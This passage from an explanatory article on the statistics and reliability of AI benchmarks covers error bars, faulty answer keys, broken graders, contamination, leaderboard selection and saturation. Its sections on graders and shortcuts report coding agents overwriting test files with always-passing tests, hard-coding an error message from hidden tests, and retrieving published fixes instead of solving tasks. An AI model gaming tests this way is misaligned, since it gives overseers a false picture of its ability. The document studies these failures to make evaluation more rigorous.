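Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this rule on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. For a small open model, ρ was about 0.74. With that value, the rule gives 100 problems from ten templates a standard error 2.8 times that of 100 unrelated problems, so they measure the model's accuracy only about as precisely as 13 unrelated problems would.

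In repeated draws, scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The second figure is about 3.5 times the first, a larger ratio than the rule gives, mainly because drawing 100 templates used up much of the available pool and left less room for variation. The ordinary confidence interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases. For the ten-template draws, it contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

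Tasks from the same software project are far less alike, so grouping matters less there. Concentrating 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks on two projects raised the typical variation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when a benchmark has very few groups, since two software projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval by the rule. This brought the interval's coverage back to between 93% and 98% for the share of problems solved on the first try, but it didn't work well for the share solved at least once in 16 tries.

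### Very small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent values follows a bell curve, however those values are distributed. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are becoming more common because difficult, realistic tasks are expensive to write.

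The formula fails most clearly when a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right. Setting p = 1 gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 questions had proved that the model never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result, which here is 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every success rate as equally likely gives nearly the same range.

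Standard intervals can also be unreliable for less extreme scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true success rate. The standard 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. When items came in groups, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should. Bayesian results depend on the starting assumptions, but the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones when the researchers varied the simulated success rates and kept the same neutral starting point.

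Both sides agree that scores need error bars and that the simple formula works on large tests. Even on GPQA Diamond, the choice of method hardly matters for scores in the middle of the scale. At 65%, the Wilson interval is 58.1% to 71.3%, and the simple formula gives 58.4% to 71.6%. The choice matters much more when a model fails all 20 tasks in a safety test. The simple formula then gives a success rate of 0% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval extends up to 16%. Since the better methods take only a line or two of code, there is little reason to use the simple formula on a small test.

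### What repeat runs can and cannot reduce

Chance enters a score in two ways. The benchmark's writers happened to choose these items and not others, and the model happened to answer them as it did on this run. Let V be the variance between items in the model's chance of success, W the average variance between runs on the same item, and K the number of runs. Then

variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

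More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On a test of 198 such items, the standard errors in percentage points would be as follows.

| Runs per item | For the score on these 198 items | For the score on all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|
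| 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 |

With enough runs, a tester can measure a model's performance on these 198 questions almost exactly. But extra runs can't reduce the uncertainty about its performance on other questions of the same kind below 2.1 points, and most of the possible reduction comes from the first few.

The two columns match the distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST, which published the work, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general. A developer checking whether an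 update has improved results on a fixed test needs only benchmark accuracy, but most readers of a published score want generalized accuracy.

Even the second figure is probably too small. It treats the benchmark's items as a random sample from a larger population, but specialists wrote the GPQA questions, and the Diamond set keeps only a filtered selection of them. A standard error can't account for how these questions differ from those a working chemist would ask.

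Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which uses all the results together to estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item. When they tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions about the data, which testers have to check. It can also show patterns that averages hide. The models tested scored about 83% on both a task about simple tables and one about logical validity. On the tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same logic question varied more from run to run. A user could improve the logic results by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, provided that answer is usually right, but this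 would help less with the tables.

Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models that a 198-question test would detect 80% of the time, and finds that ten runs instead of one reduce this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. These figures contain a small arithmetic error and should be 12.9 and 6.8, given the correlation of 0.5 that the example assumes. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.7 points, so a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond can't reliably separate two such models that are five points apart. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions in order to detect a three-point difference. But that estimate leaves out variation between runs. With a single right-or-wrong attempt per question, the same formula gives a minimum of more than 3,600 questions.

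Agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. GPT-6 Astra's 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science comes from three attempts at each of 70 tasks. If all 210 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 3.3 points, but results on the same task are likely to be correlated. If the model passed each task either every time or never, the repeats would add no information and the standard error would be 5.8 points. The true standard error lies between these two values, so the 95% margin of error is between 6.5 and 11 points.

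Miller advises against turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, to remove the variation between runs, unless testers want to study the model at that setting. At the lowest setting, a model that would otherwise pick the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time picks it every time, and one that would pick it 40% of the time never does. In Miller's example, the variation between runs disappears, but the variation between items triples.

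### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong on every run. Repeating the test then narrows the confidence interval around an inaccurate score. Researchers can find such errors only by checking the items, and several groups have done so.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. They found errors in more than 9% of the sampled questions. After adjusting for the sizes of the subjects, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. The experts' agreement on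 what counted as an error was only moderate to good in virology, but almost perfect in formal logic.

An error rate of this size lowers the highest score that a model can honestly earn. If e is the share of faulty items, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and g the rate at which its answers match the key on faulty ones, then

expected score = (1 − e) × a + e × g

If 6% of items have a wrong key, a model that answers every item correctly scores 94%. This ceiling may be slightly higher when some of the faults are only unclear wording, because the model can still happen to choose the expected answer. A model that has memorised the key can also exceed the ceiling. Gema and colleagues found cases in law and formal logic where models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, and they suggest memorisation as a possible reason.

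When models score close to 100%, errors in the answer key distort comparisons of how often they fail. For example, two models might score 90% and 93% on a 1,000-item test with 60 wrong keys, having both answered those 60 items correctly. Going by their scores, the first made 100 mistakes and the second made 70, or 30% fewer. After removing the 60 correct answers that were marked wrong, the first made 40 mistakes and the second made 10, or 75% fewer.

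The models' ranking stays the same in this example because both lost the same number of marks on the faulty items. Gema and colleagues found that rankings did change in the subjects with the most errors. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place, with 57%, to joint first, with 93%, once they removed the faulty questions. Some of that rise is probably chance, since their sample had only 43 sound virology questions, and the standard error of a 93% score on 43 questions is about four percentage points.

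Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined whether the remaining failures on old, easy benchmarks were due to the models or to errors in the benchmarks. They sampled questions from 15 benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, to produce what they call "platinum" benchmarks. In the text they report a 5% error rate for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but their table shows that they deleted 26 of 300 questions, or nearly 9%. They also deleted 352 of 600 questions about images.

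These counts are lower bounds, because the team didn't inspect a question if every model agreed with the key. The method also slightly favours the models, since it removes faulty questions that lowered their scores but keeps those that raised them. Even so, the cleaned benchmarks revealed real failures that the faulty questions had hidden. For example, most of the models tested in early 2025 gave the wrong answer to a simple question about whether a pen or the coffee it had stirred was "full of ink". For most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but no model scored 100% on most of the cleaned versions.

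Hard benchmarks can select for questions with wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%.

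Human reviewers then had to catch the wrong answers, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images, using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the official answers directly contradicted peer-reviewed research, about half were supported, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI later ran its own check and arrived at 18%, which is still a very high error rate for an answer key. The disagreement is partly about what counts as wrong, since a published paper can itself be mistaken and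 experts may dispute answers at the edge of their field.

Neither figure applies to all of HLE, because 41% of its questions are mathematics, where answers are easier to check. *HLE-Verified* (2026) examined a subset of problematic questions and found that most were clearly stated, but only about half had fully valid answers. Because the subset includes only problematic questions, its error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark either.

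The organisers report GPT-5's score on HLE as 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points. That margin comes from the standard formula for 2,500 items and covers only chance variation. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the questions, so if 30% of the answers in the key for those subjects alone were wrong, the highest score a model could get by answering correctly would fall by about five points. The effect on GPT-5's score would be much smaller, because it got most of the questions wrong, but the effect grows as models improve.

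### Broken graders

Agent tasks rarely have a simple answer key, so a program usually checks what the agent has done. Mistakes in that program can raise a score as easily as lower it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. They asked whether an agent needed the ability being tested to complete each task, and whether the grader passed only completed tasks. Seven benchmarks had flaws in the first respect, and seven had flaws in the second.

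A clear example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and refuse, and the grader checks that the booking records haven't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks and scores 38% on the section. An agent built on GPT-4o, which tried to help the customers, scored 35%.

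In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated correctness by about 31 points because it varied the numbers in its test data but not their arrangement, and so passed faulty code. OSWorld understated performance because its tasks used live websites. After some of those sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section no longer worked, which lowered the score of the best open agent by 28 points.

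Flaws like these distort comparisons more than a wrong answer key that affects all models equally. An agent that attempts every task gains less from τ-bench's grader than one that gives up easily, and only an agent that tampers with files benefits from the flaw in SWE-Lancer. Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks for their audit, so their results don't show how common such flaws are in general. Maintainers can repair a flaw once they know about it, and the team did this during the development of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. Its grader had counted certain database attacks as successful whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a log, even if the database hadn't run it. Repairing this and a second flaw reduced the overstatement of scores by 33 points.

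Many of these faults are easy to find, some without testing any AI model. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench, and running a known correct solution to each task would have caught the broken websites in OSWorld.

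## Scores raised by prior exposure to the test

Even with a correct answer key and a working grader, a model's score can rise more than its ability in four main ways. The training data may include the test items, which researchers call contamination. The developer may train the model on material made to resemble the test, much as a school drills pupils on past papers. The developer may also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Finally, an agent with tools may find the answer during the test, or satisfy the grader without doing the task.

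Prior exposure to a test does not always involve dishonesty. Contamination is often accidental, because people post benchmarks on the web and developers train models on web data. Practising for a test is also legitimate, as long as the improvement carries over to other work.

### Detecting exposure

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test items. The developer then removes the matches. Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the training data. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023 Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues showed that a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions could match GPT-4's scores on those tests.

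Benchmark authors can put a random sequence of characters, called a marker string or "canary", in their files so that developers can filter any document containing it out of their training data. A model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on at least one of the benchmark's files. A model may have been trained on the questions even if it can't complete the string, because people often repost questions without it.

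Outsiders can also write new items of equal difficulty and see whether models score lower on them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems similar to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Rewording the old items, for example by changing names and numbers, takes less work. But new numbers can make a problem harder, so a small drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

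Neither method reliably detects training on material that resembles the test, because a model trained heavily on school mathematics problems will do better on both the old items and the new ones. To detect it, testers need to measure the same ability with a different kind of test.

Testers can compare a model's scores on items published before and after the end of its training data. In 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent easy ones. Most comparisons of this kind give much less clear results.

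Suppose a model solves 240 of 300 problems from before its cut-off date (80%) and 130 of 200 from after it (65%). The standard error of the 15-point difference is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or 4.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the newer problems may be harder. Suppose an older model, trained before any of the 500 problems appeared, scores 60% on the first group and 54% on the second. Difficulty then explains about 6 of the 15 points, and exposure might explain the other 9. If the four results are independent, the 9-point estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true effect of exposure could be anything from zero to about 20 points. A conclusive estimate would need several times as many problems.

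### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests. The fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests of unrelated functions still do. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, assigning three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models.

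OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and prior exposure as its reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One task accepted only solutions containing a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

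The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, but that is still 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, which left it almost no room to improve by programming better.

A model could still raise its score by remembering material it had seen before the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model correctly gave the approximate version of the software that had introduced the parameter.

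OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task, over 15 turns, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. This shows that models from three leading developers had been exposed to some of this material. It doesn't contradict GSM1k, which had found little effect on the best models' scores two years earlier, because OpenAI reported neither how many tasks each model remembered nor how many points this added. The models may also have learnt some of the fixes from the projects' public code, without ever seeing the benchmark, though that would still raise their scores.

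OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks on which it had found much less contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so a top score of 80% means that models were passing many of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

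No single benchmark has replaced SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, and the index now uses other coding tests.

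### Agents that look up the answer

Benchmarks built from old software bugs have an obvious weakness because the fixes have already been published. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the web, but in 9% of all attempts it searched the project's stored history, which still contained later changes. In another case, an agent obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the exact error message they required.

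Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. That 14-point drop is large, but much smaller than the roughly 55 points (63% of the original score) that came from retrieved fixes, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks by itself. The older Opus 4.6 dropped by less than a point. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped the most, which makes it hard to dismiss the study as marketing.

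In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied three open models on two benchmarks and had the same models judge every attempt by majority vote. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the models tried to take a shortcut in 61% to 90% of attempts when they had internet access. For one model, 72% of all attempts passed with the help of a shortcut. Cutting off internet access hardly changed how often the models tried to take shortcuts, but it lowered their scores.

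| Benchmark | Model | Standard access | Restricted access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | Jain |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | Jain |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | Ludwig and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | Ludwig and colleagues |
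| DeepSWE | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 62.2% | 57.8% | Ludwig and colleagues |
| DeepSWE | GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.5% | 64.0% | Ludwig and colleagues |

Scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, fell much less. Agents with internet access tried shortcuts in 55% to 89% of attempts, but at most 8% of attempts passed because of one. Writing new tasks therefore limited how much shortcuts raised scores, but didn't stop agents from trying them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that nearly every model tested looked for answers to unseen tasks when none were available, though Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

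The word "cheating" is debatable here, because the standard prompt in Ludwig and colleagues' study neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution, and a programmer who found a published repair at work would be foolish to ignore it. The researchers also counted code that a model wrote from memory as a shortcut. When they told the agents to work out their own solutions, the rate of attempted shortcuts fell to 14% or less on both benchmarks. With internet access and this instruction, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 76.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual, the same as it had scored without either. Removing internet access and adding the instruction therefore gave the same result, which is good evidence that the original 89.6% was too high.

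An instruction works only if the agent follows it, so testers also need to close the leaks and read the transcripts. They can also look for a score that jumps on one benchmark but not on others. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend while its results on other benchmarks did not jump. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, traces the gain to project histories that the test's software had left in place. Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one of the top models lost 21 points when researchers in China closed four kinds of leak in the same benchmark.

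### Choosing which results to publish

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into ratings, which are used to rank the models. The site has no fixed list of questions to memorise, but a developer can still enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will score higher by chance. If the chance error in a rating is typically 10 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good versions will be rated about 6 points too high on average, and the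 highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points.

To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer could benefit from that noise by picking the copy with the higher rating.

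The two sides disagree far more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena has the better argument about luck, because new votes correct a lucky start, but they don't remove real differences in how well each version pleases Arena's voters. Two versions of another model got 1,059 and 1,097, and a developer that can try both has an advantage over one that enters a single version. LMArena considers trying several versions a benefit because it helps developers find their best model.

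Singh and colleagues also studied training on material that resembles the test. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different. The experiment still shows that training on material similar to a test can raise the test score much more than it improves general ability.

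Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would label the model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

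### Private items and the FrontierMath dispute

Keeping test items secret is the obvious remedy for contamination, but whoever pays for them may want to see them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark then became public. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

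Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back. Under the same terms, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Replying to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material.

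Epoch's held-back problems give some idea of whether this access raised OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the 53 others. The standard error of that ten-point gap is about 7.5 points, so it could easily be chance. On the hardest problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the 28 that OpenAI could see (25%) than on the 20 that it couldn't (55%). GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern (18% and 50%), and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of overfitting.

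That is reassuring, but the held-back sets are too small to rule out a moderate advantage from prior exposure. Their problems may also be easier, which would hide such an advantage. Testing other companies' models, which have seen neither group of problems, on both would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Secrecy isn't permanent either, since a tester who uses a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. It is unclear whether private tests stay useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found little effect, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private.

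Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions limits the damage from any one leak. But specialists have to write and check each new set, and scores on different sets aren't directly comparable unless some models are tested on both. Replacing the questions also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar problems, which works better the more closely each new set resembles the last.

Outside testers can remove a developer's control over which results appear. Epoch scored the released version of o3 at about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, whereas OpenAI had announced 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or a different subset of the problems. None of these explanations involves contamination, but without Epoch's test the public would have had only the higher score. Outside testers still need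 money and early access to models, and Epoch got both from OpenAI.

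## Saturation: when a benchmark stops separating models

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps prevent leaks, but the benchmark can still become too easy as models improve. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together just below the maximum, and the benchmark no longer shows which of them is better. Researchers call this saturation, and it is the usual reason a well-known test disappears from developers' announcements.

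### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the top models are tied well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. On LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, the best five models scored within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%. Such a tie may mean that the models are equally good, that the test is too noisy to separate them, or that faulty questions limit all their scores. The tie can end when developers find a better method, as happened on several mathematics tests when models began to reason at length before answering.

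Models can surpass human experts on a benchmark before they saturate it. In 2024, OpenAI had experts with doctorates take GPQA Diamond. They scored about 70%, while the company's o1 model scored about 78%. Model scores kept rising for almost two more years.

A benchmark can be saturated for one group of models and useful for another. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected scores for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model. It scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, both about as high as any model's score. But it trailed the best model by 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and by 11.2% to 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Judged only on the two saturated tests, it would have seemed to match the leaders. Saturation also depends on the test set-up. ARC-AGI-3 separates the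 leading models clearly on its standard set-up but hardly at all on the adapted one.

### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues calculate how large the gap between the first and fifth models is relative to its standard error. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and m is the number of items, then

standard error of the gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

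saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the models are exactly tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The researchers call saturation "very high" at 0.9 or above, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7 and "low" from 0.01 to 0.3.

Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 1,000 items. Counting every item, the standard error of the gap is 1.28 points, R is 1.56 and the index is about 0.09, which counts as low. But the researchers normally set m to the square root of the number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. For the same scores, the standard error then rises to 7.2 points, R falls to 0.28 and the index rises to 0.93, which counts as very high.

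The study uses the square root because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. Using a smaller number makes some sense, because prompts and grading also affect scores, and adding items doesn't reduce those effects. But no statistical principle requires the square root in particular, and the choice matters a great deal. The table applies both versions to five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as examples.

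| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, square root of items | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.01 (very low) |

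The order of the five stays the same, but every label changes. In the researchers' own check on all 60 benchmarks, the two versions also rank the benchmarks very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) keep the same label. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth also changes the label of about half the benchmarks.

Using all the items doesn't give reliable labels either. If five models were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 1.6 of these standard errors. A gap of that size gives an index of about 0.07, so the full-item version would tend to label the benchmark as having low saturation even though the models are equally good. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how tightly their top scores bunch together, but poor for counting how many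 are saturated. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has the highest index in the table even though the best model still misses a fifth of the marks.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The 60 benchmarks are all text-only, and most appeared in at least five reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025. On the square-root version of the index, 29 of them had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Because the labels depend so much on the formula, "nearly half" is only a rough indication that saturation is common.

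Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share among the newer benchmarks suggests that a popular test may be useful for comparing the best models for little more than a year or two.

The finding that private tests did no better than public ones is weak evidence, because there were only four private tests and a different result on one would change their rate by 25 percentage points. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40%. That decision is compatible with the finding, because private questions make it harder to raise a score without raising ability, but even if they never leak, a better model can still find them easy.

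Larger tests were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend them for that reason. This finding follows partly from the formula, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. The advice is still sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than those written by paid crowd workers, but the crowd-written tests were also older on average. The researchers report less saturation in expert-written tests of comparable age, which is some evidence that expert authorship slows saturation, though dividing the benchmarks by both age and type leaves few to compare. Multilingual tests also seemed to take longer to saturate, which the researchers attribute mostly to their being 16 months newer on average. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

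### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 led that year with 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions are faulty, so the practical ceiling is near 93%.

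Lee suggests that the differences between recent models could be random noise. Sampling error from the choice of questions is too small to explain them, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a score of 90% a standard error of only a quarter of a percentage point. But a different prompt could easily shift a score by a point or two. The faulty questions are a bigger problem, since they could account for up to two thirds of the marks GPT-4.1 lost.

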